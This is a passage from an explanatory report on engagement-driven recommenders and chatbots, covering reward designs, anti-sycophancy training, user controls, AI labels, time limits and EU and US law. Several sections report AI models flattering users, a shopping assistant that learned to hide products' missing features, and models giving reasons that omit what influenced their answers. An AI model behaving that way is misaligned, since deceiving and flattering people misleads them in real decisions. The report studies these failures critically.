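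Kuaishou tested the method for seven days in its Brazilian app, on 7.32% of devices, with decoders for watch time, sharing and new content. Time in the app rose by 0.37%, the number of users still active after a week by 0.19%, and the new-content measure by 2.09%. Watch time and sharing are forms of use, and promoting new content mainly helps creators. But a company could train another decoder on posts that people said were worth their time, and the small corrections suit signals as rare as survey answers. The quota would guarantee such posts a place among the candidates, but a separate ranking stage would still decide what users see.

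Researchers at Spotify steer a model without retraining it. In Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, the software builds a playlist song by song, each time taking the song with the highest

$$p(\text{song}\mid\text{history, playlist so far})+\lambda\,b(\text{song})$$

where *b* is the song's contribution to the second goal. The weight *λ* rises when the playlist falls behind its target and drops when it gets ahead. Suppose the target is three designated songs out of ten, *λ* starts at 1 and the step size is 0.5. After an ordinary song *λ* becomes 1.16, and after a designated one it would instead become 0.70.

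In a test with about a million users, the designated songs' share of streams rose by 5.44%, compared with 3.60% with a fixed weight, and total listening didn't fall. Users skipped 0.16% more songs than the control group, so the paper's claim of "zero cost to user satisfaction" depends on measuring satisfaction by minutes played. The paper doesn't disclose which songs Spotify wanted to promote. They might have been songs by new artists or songs that earn Spotify more, and the same formula would work for either.

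### Rewarding what happens after the click

Sometimes a company keeps engagement as the target but measures it better. Notification systems trained on taps alone tend towards clickbait. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the videos that a person watches after tapping a Kuaishou notification.

| What the user does | Points |
|---|---|
| Watches properly, opens the author's profile or lingers over the comments | +2 |
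| Likes, follows, shares or comments | +1 |
| Leaves quickly | −2 |
| Marks the video as disliked | −5 |
| Reports the video | −10 |

The model now loses two points when a misleading notification leads a user to open a video and close it at once. Complete plays rose by 0.90% and shares by 7.57% compared with training on taps alone. The whole system, which also recommends authors, increased daily users by 0.181% compared with Kuaishou's older pipeline.

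These are real improvements, but every point in the reward depends on use. A repair video that someone watches properly and then puts into practice scores 2, while an insulting video that the same person watches, shares and argues about in the comments scores at least 4. The shares and complete plays are also weak evidence of satisfaction, because the system is rewarded for both.

The training also compares each video only with the others in the same session. Suppose a user reports one video, dislikes a second and quickly leaves a third, and the videos receive rewards of −10, −5 and −2. The second and third are above the average of −5.67, so training makes the model more likely to recommend them, although the user rejected all three. A session that the user later regrets can change the model as much as one they are glad of.

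### Training a chatbot not to flatter

The simplest change for chatbots is to the training examples. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned language models on invented conversations in which a user states an opinion about a claim, and the opinion is unrelated to whether the claim is true. A model can't do well on these examples by agreeing with the user. After the training, the models repeated users' views less often.

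Another option is to ask for ratings later, when users can better judge the results of the advice. The café owner from the opening section rates the chatbot's advice before the first rent bill arrives. In 2025, researchers at Princeton led by Kaiqu Liang trained an assistant to advise shoppers. When trained on immediate ratings, it learned to hide that products lacked features the shopper wanted. The researchers then had raters judge the advice after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out. The resulting assistant misled people less, and human participants reached their goals more often and were more satisfied. The method depends on a believable simulation, which is much harder to build for advice about a marriage than for advice about buying a television.

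A developer can also subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score in training. OpenAI reported that the rate of sycophancy fell from over 14% to under 6% on prompts that invite flattery, and that in a sample of real traffic it fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, compared with GPT-4o.

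Small changes in the penalty have large effects, because training amplifies small differences in reward. In the earlier two-answer example, the flattering answer had a reward 0.405 higher than the other, and training raised its share of replies from 10% to 86%. A penalty of 0.3 would reduce that share to 24%, a penalty of 0.405 would keep it at the original 10%, and a penalty of 0.5 would reduce it to 4%.

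### Written rules

Companies also write down how a chatbot should behave and train it on the text. Anthropic's models use the company's constitution to write example conversations and rank possible replies. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The table compares the October 2025 Model Spec with the January 2026 constitution.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The tone may suit the user, but the facts must not change with the way a question is put. The model should offer constructive criticism, not constant praise. | The model should avoid flattery and not tell even white lies. Users may ask for feedback with no softening. |
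| Engagement | The model must not pursue OpenAI's revenue as a goal of its own. | The model should be engaging only as a trusted friend is, because time with them is worthwhile. |
| Dependence | The model should support users' ties to other people and discourage isolation and emotional reliance on itself. | Reliance is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection. The model can give emotional support while caring that the person has other sources of it. |

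Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents mostly agree on flattery. Anthropic's standard for dependence is harder to meet, because the model has to predict what a user would endorse on reflection. A programmer who wants working code probably doesn't mind never learning to write it, but a student might. OpenAI's rule against emotional reliance is easier to check, but may be too strict for someone housebound with few people to talk to.

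OpenAI made its plainest promise about engagement outside the Model Spec, when it announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026 and said that it does not optimise for time spent. This promise does not rule out optimising for how many people come back each day.

Models don't follow these rules reliably. GPT-6 Astra still flattered users in the FIGS tests, and Claude Sonnet 5 often accepted false claims under pressure in SPINE. These tests can't show how much the written rules helped, because nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained without them.

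### When the correction goes too far

A penalty for agreement can teach a model to contradict people who are right. Suppose the café owner's budget is complete, and an untrained chatbot would say so 90% of the time. Raters again give agreement an advantage of 0.405, but a crude detector subtracts 0.8 whenever the chatbot agrees. After training, the chatbot confirms that the budget is complete only 15% of the time. The same penalty reduces false reassurance to 0.2%, so the chatbot would get an excellent score on a test that contained only bad budgets.

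Real detectors make this kind of mistake. In the rerun of SycEval described earlier, the grader counted some corrections of real errors as sycophancy. Training on those labels would teach a model to defend its mistakes, so the training data should include examples where the user is right as well as examples where the user is wrong.

A model can also become cold. Many users complained that GPT-5 was less friendly than GPT-4o, and some grieved for the older model. OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again within days. About a week after launch, it made GPT-5 warmer and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Anthropic ran into the same problem on a smaller scale. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of conversations where an older model had been flattering the user, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku's training had put more weight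 on pushing back, which could feel excessive to users.

Warmth and honesty conflict in some experiments. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford trained five models to sound warmer. Error rates rose by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models endorsed false beliefs more often, especially when the user seemed sad. But the researchers had rewarded only warmth. The FIGS instructions that asked for both warmth and honesty reduced sycophancy without making models colder. So the conflict seems to come largely from optimising one quality and ignoring the other.

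### Who decides, and what it costs

Every alternative to engagement requires somebody to decide what is good for the user, which critics call paternalism. The criticism applies least to surveys, because a company that acts on users' answers about their own time is deferring to them. It applies more to quality scores, which impose the judgement of raters or engineers, and most to bridging, which serves a social aim that users may not share. The feeds that added news or posts defying stereotypes made people's experience slightly worse, and most of those people had probably not opened Facebook to feel warmer towards the other party. Moral outrage is also sometimes justified, and ranking it lower may quieten a campaign against a real injustice.

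Engagement ranking also rests on value judgments. People at the company choose to count a reply as worth ten likes, and the user never agreed to that. The better objection to replacing it is that a company can keep the same power while giving its objective a kinder name. Former Facebook employees say the company chose the question "Is this good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note more generally that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial decision. To make such choices visible, Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish their weights, their measures of long-term value and the targets by which they judge their own teams. They also want users to have a choice of feeds, with protective defaults for children.

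The disagreement is sharper for chatbots because some people want the flattering version. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is several hundred thousand people. An adult who enjoys praise has a reasonable claim to it. The claim is weaker when the person is relying on the praise to decide whether to sign a lease, because they presumably want accurate information about the rent.

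The measured commercial losses are often small. YouTube's loss of watch time was temporary, and time spent fell by only seconds a day in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Several platforms said at the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Companies publish the changes they are proud of, so failures that caused larger losses may be missing from the record.

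A team with quarterly targets finds it hard to accept even a small or temporary loss of engagement. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT had told staff the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and that the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Managers decide which model to release, so under such a target they may reject a model trained with a penalty for flattery if users like it less.

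## Which interface designs inform users and give them control?

A company can give users some say over what they see without changing its objective. It can add a button for unwanted videos, a box where users describe the feed they want, a label on AI content or a choice of tones for a chatbot. Any of these can fail because few people use it, it changes little, or the change leaves users no better off. Companies publish some figures on use, and outsiders have tested how a few controls affect the feed, but hardly anyone has measured whether users benefit.

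### Buttons for unwanted videos

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls for rejecting recommendations. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* concludes that they don't work. The 22,722 participants installed a browser extension that added a button to every recommended video. Depending on a participant's randomly assigned group, pressing the button triggered one of YouTube's own controls or, as Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* explains, did nothing. The researchers rated the similarity of 40,000 pairs of videos to judge whether later recommendations resembled the rejected ones.

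According to Engadget, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, deleting a video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found that YouTube's "Not interested" button worked best for removing unwanted recommendations. Their simulated users watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right, and then pressed the button whenever another appeared on the homepage. On average, this removed 88% of the homepage recommendations on that topic. No control had much effect on the videos YouTube suggests beside the one playing.

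Both results may be right, because the simulated users rejected the topic at every opportunity and watched nothing in the meantime, while Mozilla's participants used YouTube as usual. The button can evidently work for very persistent users, but 11% is probably closer to what most people get. Many people get no benefit because they have never used it. In a survey of 300 American users by Liu and colleagues, 44% didn't know the button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it against unwanted recommendations, so fewer than half of all respondents had ever done so.

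TikTok puts its "Not interested" button in the share menu or behind a long press. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the button with copies of the same account. They recorded the messages one account sent to TikTok while it watched cooking videos and replayed them from new accounts, which then got similar feeds. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last figure was not statistically different from the share of cooking videos shown to an account with no known interests.

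The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again and compared them with accounts that kept rejecting it. They called it a relapse if the first group got significantly more videos on the topic than the second.

| | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

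A relapse may suit a user who is returning to an old hobby such as cooking, but for somebody trying to stop gambling, it means that one evening of viewing can undo a deliberate request. Earlier in the experiment, new accounts that searched for a topic and then watched videos on it soon got feeds in which 38% to 45% of the videos were on that topic. The relapse test had no matching group of new accounts, so it can't show whether TikTok was using data on the old interest or only responding to the new viewing.

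Audit results may also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small differences in how the simulated users behaved also changed the results.

### Describing a feed in words

With a button, users can reject only what they have already been shown, and they can't explain why. Someone who rejects a war film may object to war, blood or the lead actor. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the list of numbers that represents a user with a short description that the user can read and rewrite.

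In their invented example, a film fan liked *The Shawshank Redemption* but not *The Hangover* or *Saving Private Ryan*. The system writes that this person likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies and films about the Second World War. It suggests *The Green Mile*, but also *The Waterboy*. The fan corrects the description to say that they dislike drunken behaviour and most violence, but are happy with more refined romantic comedies. The system then suggests *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*.

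Under this proposal, the system has to recommend from the description alone. If it also kept a hidden record of clicks, a user could delete a sentence from the description and see no difference in the recommendations. The description also has to be short enough for people to read, which limits how much it can capture. But users can state an aspiration that their past behaviour doesn't show, such as wanting to watch more documentaries. In the potato-chip model, this would let users give instructions when their thoughtful side is in control instead of their impulsive side.

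Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a screen that shows an AI-written summary of the user's interests and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. The feature began with short videos in December 2025 and also covered the main feed by June 2026. Posts chosen because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running".

On Threads, Meta's text-based app, people can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. The request lasts three days, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). The time limit suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series better than someone who wants to stop seeing diet advice, who would also have to say so in public. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's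 Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports the head of Threads as saying that engaging with requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. A temporary request for more of something can therefore have a lasting effect if the user engages with the posts it brings up.

Instagram doesn't claim that the summary is the only basis for its recommendations, and its announcements include no figures on how many people edit it or whether they like the results. An audit like the one on TikTok could at least measure how much an edit changes the feed.

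### What an editable profile costs

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a recommender built around such a profile and measures the resulting loss in accuracy. One model describes each product photograph, film trailer or song in words. A language model then merges the descriptions of everything a user chose into a profile, without seeing any titles or artists' names. Another model is trained to turn the profile into a list of numbers resembling the one an ordinary recommender would have learned for the same person. A copy of that recommender's scoring step uses the list to rank the catalogue.

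For each dataset, the table compares the best ordinary recommender with the best version that uses an editable profile. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for correct items near the top of a list of 100.

| | Ordinary | Editable profile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.515 | 0.496 | −4% |
| Clothes | 0.270 | 0.222 | −18% |
| Songs | 0.462 | 0.338 | −27% |

The paper's claim that giving users control only modestly reduces accuracy holds for films but not songs. Words may capture much less of why somebody likes a song than of why they like a thriller. But the score measures how well the system predicts past behaviour, so a profile scores worse if the user has edited it to escape old habits. Only a trial with real users could show whether people would accept less accurate predictions in return for more control.

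Writing or rewriting a profile took about 10 to 13 seconds in tests, and using it to choose items took a fraction of a second. Waiting ten seconds after an occasional edit seems tolerable.

### Does the explanation give the real reason?

When an app labels a post "From Running", it gives the user's interest in running as the reason for showing it. This explanation is faithful if that interest helped cause the recommendation. If the software chose the post for another reason, such as a high predicted watch time, and then generated a plausible explanation, the label is a justification after the fact. Radlinski and colleagues note that most research on explaining recommendations has produced simplified justifications of this kind.

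An explanation can affect a generative recommender's choice only if the model writes it before choosing. PushDualGen, Kuaishou's notification model, generates the video's ID first and its optional explanation afterwards, so the explanation can't have affected the choice. OneRec-Think writes its reasoning before the ID, so the reasoning could have affected the choice, but the order doesn't prove that it did. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models can give reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and wrote fluent reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

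A better test is to remove the stated reason and see whether the recommendation changes. Öncel and colleagues did this for whole profiles. They had a language model delete every reference to one attribute, such as horror, and compared the top *K* recommendations before and after:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{horror items after the edit}-\text{horror items before}}{K}$$

If deleting "horror" from the profile cuts the number of horror films in the top 20 from 6 to 1, Δ is −0.25, and the profile was influencing the list. If Δ stays near zero whichever attribute is deleted, the profile has little or no influence on the list. In a second test, the model added an attribute that the profile lacked, which should make Δ positive.

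Deleting a liked genre from a user's profile clearly lowered that genre's share of recommendations under all seven recommenders the team adapted. Adding a genre worked well for some genres and poorly for others. Drama was hard to move in either direction, partly because half the films in the catalogue count as drama. Stating a dislike was also less reliable than deleting a like. Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" reliably reduced horror films only when the training profiles included dislikes. A user who types "no gambling" has no way of knowing whether the system was trained on dislikes.

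This test shows only that the profile matters on average. To check whether a particular sentence explains why a particular film was recommended, a researcher would delete the sentence and see whether the film leaves the list. The researcher should also compare this with a harmless edit elsewhere in the profile, because any rewording may change the list. Outsiders could apply the same method to Instagram by copying an account, deleting "running" from one copy and comparing the two feeds. In a 2024 audit of TikTok's explanations for why it recommends videos, Sepehr Mousavi and colleagues found that some of the stated reasons didn't match what their test accounts had done.

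Even a faithful explanation may not help the user choose. In 2005 Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney asked a small group to rate books from the explanation alone, and again after learning more about the books. People overestimated a book when the explanation showed how readers with similar tastes had rated it, and judged it more accurately when the explanation used keywords from its contents. A company that tests explanations by counting clicks would probably prefer the first kind.

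### Labels on AI content

Labels for AI-made content give users information without changing the feed, but few people interact with them. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that the "AI info" label appeared over 380 billion times on Facebook in 29 days of October 2024, and that people tapped it or took some other action about 26 million times. On Instagram the figures were over a trillion and about 60 million. That is roughly one action for every 15,000 appearances. A label can inform people who never tap it, but Meta counts an appearance whenever the label is on the screen, whether or not anyone notices it.

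When people do notice a label, it makes them somewhat more sceptical, even of things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Many participants assumed that an AI had written the whole article with no human involvement.

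A message doesn't always become less persuasive when people doubt its source. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 Americans, AI-written arguments about public policy moved people's views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling the arguments as AI-written made no significant difference to this effect, although most readers believed the label. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky similarly found that fake videos of people confessing to crimes still influenced participants who had read a warning and believed it.

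Incomplete labelling can also mislead users. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more inclined to believe the false headlines without them. Similarly, labelling only some AI videos could make people more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones are real.

In December 2026 Meta made AI labels compulsory for more material. Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* explains that a photo, video or recording needs a label if someone could reasonably mistake it for a real one. If Meta detects one without a label, it stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the account, and it may restrict the whole account after repeated failures. Cartoons and minor edits are exempt. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that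 creators can restore a post's reach by adding the label or asking for a review.

Meta says the label itself doesn't reduce a post's reach, according to ETV Bharat's *Instagram Makes AI Labels Compulsory For Realistic Photos Under New Meta Rules* (2026). But if viewers like labelled posts less, a ranking model that predicts engagement will show them to fewer people. Suppose this shrinks a creator's audience by 10%, while getting caught without a label shrinks it by 80%. If Meta catches one unlabelled post in ten, creators who hide their use of AI lose 8% on average, so they still do better than if they had labelled it. If Meta catches two in ten, the average loss rises to 16% and labelling is the better choice. The penalty for repeat offenders makes hiding AI use even riskier.

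So the rule depends on detection, and Engadget quotes Meta admitting that its technology makes mistakes and misses content. Creators don't always disclose their use of AI, and the technical marks that editing tools leave in a file can disappear. Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, given how much harmful AI video it has failed to remove. Instagram also adds a "captured with a camera" label to some real photos, but a photo without the label may also be real.

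The rule covers images, video and audio, so it wouldn't have required a label on the text of the invented articles in Meta's "For You" test. A label also wouldn't have helped readers of the butler story much, because knowing that an AI wrote it is less useful than a link to the comedy it came from.

### Autoplay, delays and time limits

Other designs make it slightly harder to keep using an app. Autoplay makes it easier, because the next episode starts unless the viewer acts. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied 76 Netflix users and had some of them turn autoplay off. The app one sec adds a pause before another app opens, shows a message and lets users decide not to continue. David Grüning and colleagues followed 280 of its users for six weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's study of digital addiction, described earlier, let people set their own daily limits.

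TikTok gives teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes, after which they can enter a passcode to continue. Internal documents that became public through a lawsuit in 2024 include the company's own test of the limit. Some of the clearest numbers on break reminders come from an online casino, where Michael Auer and colleagues studied a pop-up message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games.

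| Design | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay off | Roughly 20 minutes less viewing a day | Not known beyond the study |
| Pause before an app opens | 36% of attempts abandoned, and attempts fell by 37% | From the first week to the sixth |
| Limits that people set themselves | 22 minutes less use a day | About twelve weeks |
| TikTok's default limit for teenagers | From 108.5 to 107 minutes a day | Not known |
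| Pop-up after 1,000 games | Sessions that stopped there rose from 0.1% to 1.1% | Not measured |

The pop-up made gamblers about nine times as likely to stop, but 99% kept gambling. The limits in the addiction study had a much larger effect than TikTok's limit, which had almost none. One likely reason is that participants in the addiction study set their own limits in advance. Some also had to wait up to 20 minutes before they could override a limit, and others couldn't override it at all that day.

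The one sec figures probably overstate what the app would do for the general public. People had installed it because they wanted to cut down, and the field study had no control group, so some of the 37% could be due to their new resolve rather than the app. In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the option to back out mattered most, the delay also helped, and the message asking people to reflect made no clear difference. This suggests that reminders consisting only of a message may not work well.

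Interventions can also become less effective with repetition. Geza Kovacs and colleagues found this in a 2018 study of HabitLab, a browser extension that used interventions such as a visible timer to help people spend less time on chosen sites. Switching between several interventions worked better than repeating one, but more people uninstalled the extension.

Less use isn't always a benefit, since an hour saved on Netflix may go to YouTube. The participants who could set limits also reported fewer signs of phone addiction, which suggests that they welcomed the change, although knowing what the tool was for may have influenced their answers. Instagram reported in 2021 that over 90% of teenagers who turned on its break reminders kept them on. This shows that the reminders didn't annoy them much, but it doesn't measure whether they took breaks.

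### Who proposes the controls?

One of the documents about TikTok's time limit listed public trust through media coverage as a measure of the limit's success, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce the time users spent on the app. By these criteria, the limit could succeed even if it reduced use by only ninety seconds a day.

Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, argue that this is a general weakness in how companies build recommenders. Designers spot an opportunity, try an idea on old data, perhaps show it to a small group and then run an A/B test. Users can affect the result only through measures the designers chose. The paper proposes participatory design, in which users, creators and others affected by the system help decide what it is for and how to test it. The method began in Scandinavia, where trade unions wanted workers to have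 a say over the technology in their workplaces.

Users who help design a feed might ask for things that no team with an engagement target would suggest, such as a feed that ends at eleven. Ekstrand and colleagues argue for involving users in this way but don't test it. Outside social media, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of how they would share out donations, and the system counted each model's choice as a vote on where a delivery should go. In a test on past donations, this method would have sent more food to poorer areas without longer journeys. A feed with a billion users is much harder to design this way, because a workshop can include only a few of them and the company can ignore what they decide.

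### Settings and reminders for chatbots

Chatbot users can ask for a different kind of reply. ChatGPT has offered a choice of personalities since August 2025, and OpenAI later added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company hasn't published a trial testing whether people who choose a blunter personality make better decisions.

The FIGS tests of instructions about accuracy and warmth showed that the wording of a request affects the reply. According to ScienceAlert, a working paper from the UK AI Security Institute found that a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. Daniel Khashabi of Johns Hopkins University said that when people state their views more emphatically, models flatter them more. So the café owner should get a more honest answer to "What does this budget leave out?" than to "I'm sure this budget is solid."

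This advice is free and easy to follow, but it only works if the user wants criticism. The people who most need a frank reply may be the least likely to ask for one, just as some of GPT-4o's most devoted users objected to losing it. A company can reach them only by changing the default. Myra Cheng, who led the Stanford study on quarrels, suggested instructing chatbots to challenge users more, for instance by starting a reply with "Wait a minute".

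Changing only how a reply is presented seems to do much less. In the Stanford experiments, flattery had about as much effect when it came in a more neutral tone or with a notice that it was from an AI. According to ScienceAlert, Cheng's co-author Cinoo Lee concluded that the effect depends on what the chatbot tells people about their actions. Reminders that the user is talking to a machine, which some laws now require, are therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

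A less human manner may reduce attachment instead. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking versions of the model, so they would probably bond less with a more detached one. It might also comfort them less. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, have argued that repeated reminders that a chatbot is software could hurt lonely users, most of whom already know this. A reminder during a painful conversation may sound like a rejection.

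Lee also suggested that the chatbot acknowledge how the user feels and then ask what the other person might be feeling, or tell the user to close the app and talk to that person. A trial could compare such a chatbot with an ordinary one and check a month later whether the two people were on speaking terms.

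## What do laws and courts require of these designs?

Companies offer most of the controls described so far voluntarily and can withdraw them. A law or court order can make a control compulsory, but only for the services it covers. The EU has separate rules for online platforms and for AI systems, some American states have separate laws on feeds and on companion chatbots, and China has rules for chatbots that behave like people. Few of these rules mention feeds that generate their own stories.

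### European rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to all online platforms except those run by the smallest firms since February 2024. It defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public. Article 25 forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. There is a large exception for practices that EU consumer and data-protection law already covers. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count more than others.

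Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning predictions drawn from personal data. According to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an unnamed EU official said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require the same platforms to assess the risks their design creates, including risks to mental health, and to take effective measures against them.

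### The case against TikTok

The European Commission is using Articles 34 and 35 against TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, it objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission says TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

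In November 2026 the Commission went further and challenged the signals the recommender uses. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, which would mean setting its weight to zero in the weighted score from the first section.

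The complaint fits the audit described earlier, in which a rejected topic sometimes returned once an account started watching it again. But without viewing time, the software would have much less information about what people like, because most of them rarely press any button.

Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok rejects them. It can still respond or offer changes. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By early November the Commission had not fined TikTok under the act, mitk.am reported. In July it reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook, according to Eunews (2026).

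### Manipulation and disclosure under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI systems, including those outside platforms. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

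A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in susceptible people, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, could well meet this test. One that makes people slightly less willing to apologise probably wouldn't, because the harm is too small. Lawyers could also argue over whether "purposefully" covers flattery that emerged from training. However, the ban covers techniques that have a distorting effect as well as those that aim for one, so a company can't rely on good intentions alone.

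Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people are told that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of AI generators must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, sound and video. The 2026 amendments gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add those marks.

### An off switch for adults

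On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Its proposed ban on manipulative interfaces resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but would apply to every trader with an online interface (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). The proposal also lists dark patterns that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing an offer.

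Article 17 concerns features that keep people using a product. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds that adults would have the right to switch off:

- autoplay and other uninterrupted viewing without regular stopping points;
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity;
- rewards for using the product more often or at set times;
- features that simulate a personal relationship.

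Consumer law has traditionally focused on purchases. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal also counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A feed that keeps someone up until two in the morning could therefore break the law even if the person buys nothing.

The main dispute is over whether these features should be on by default. The Commission considered keeping them off until users turned them on, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and people's experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that rejecting it leaves users to protect themselves, and fears a repeat of cookie banners. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.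 People who answer consultations aren't a random sample, so the figure is weak evidence of what most users want.

The 0.2% figure for TikTok suggests that an off switch alone would change little, though it doesn't show whether people want the profiled feed or are unaware of the alternative. If autoplay were off by default, people who enjoy it would lose little, because they could switch it on in a few seconds. The case for turning simulated relationships off by default is weaker, because somebody who downloads a companion app has already asked for that feature.

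The European Parliament and member states have yet to take positions, and the act would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force. A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, would ban addictive features for minors. According to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*, chatbots would also have to be off by default for minors and could not simulate relationships in ways that create emotional dependency.

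### State laws on feeds and companions

In the United States, California and New York have each passed one law on feeds and another on companion chatbots.

| Law | Main duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California, addictive feeds | Get a parent's consent before showing a minor a personalised feed of users' posts, or sending notifications at night or during school hours | The feed rules cover users the company knows to be minors; the act schedules age checks from 1 January 2027 |
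| New York, addictive feeds | Get a parent's consent before showing a minor such a feed or sending notifications about it at night | 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules, which she published in draft in September 2025 |
| California, companion chatbots | Tell users it is an AI if they might think otherwise; have a procedure for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Since 1 January 2026 |
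| New York, companion chatbots | Have a procedure for suicidal users; remind everybody that they are not talking to a person, at least every three hours | Since 5 November 2025 |

Technology companies challenged California's feed law in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it, but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

The companion chatbot laws mostly require reminders and crisis procedures, and don't regulate what the chatbots are trained to do. An earlier draft of California's law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that part. A company can therefore comply with the final version and still optimise for return visits.

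### Suing over the design

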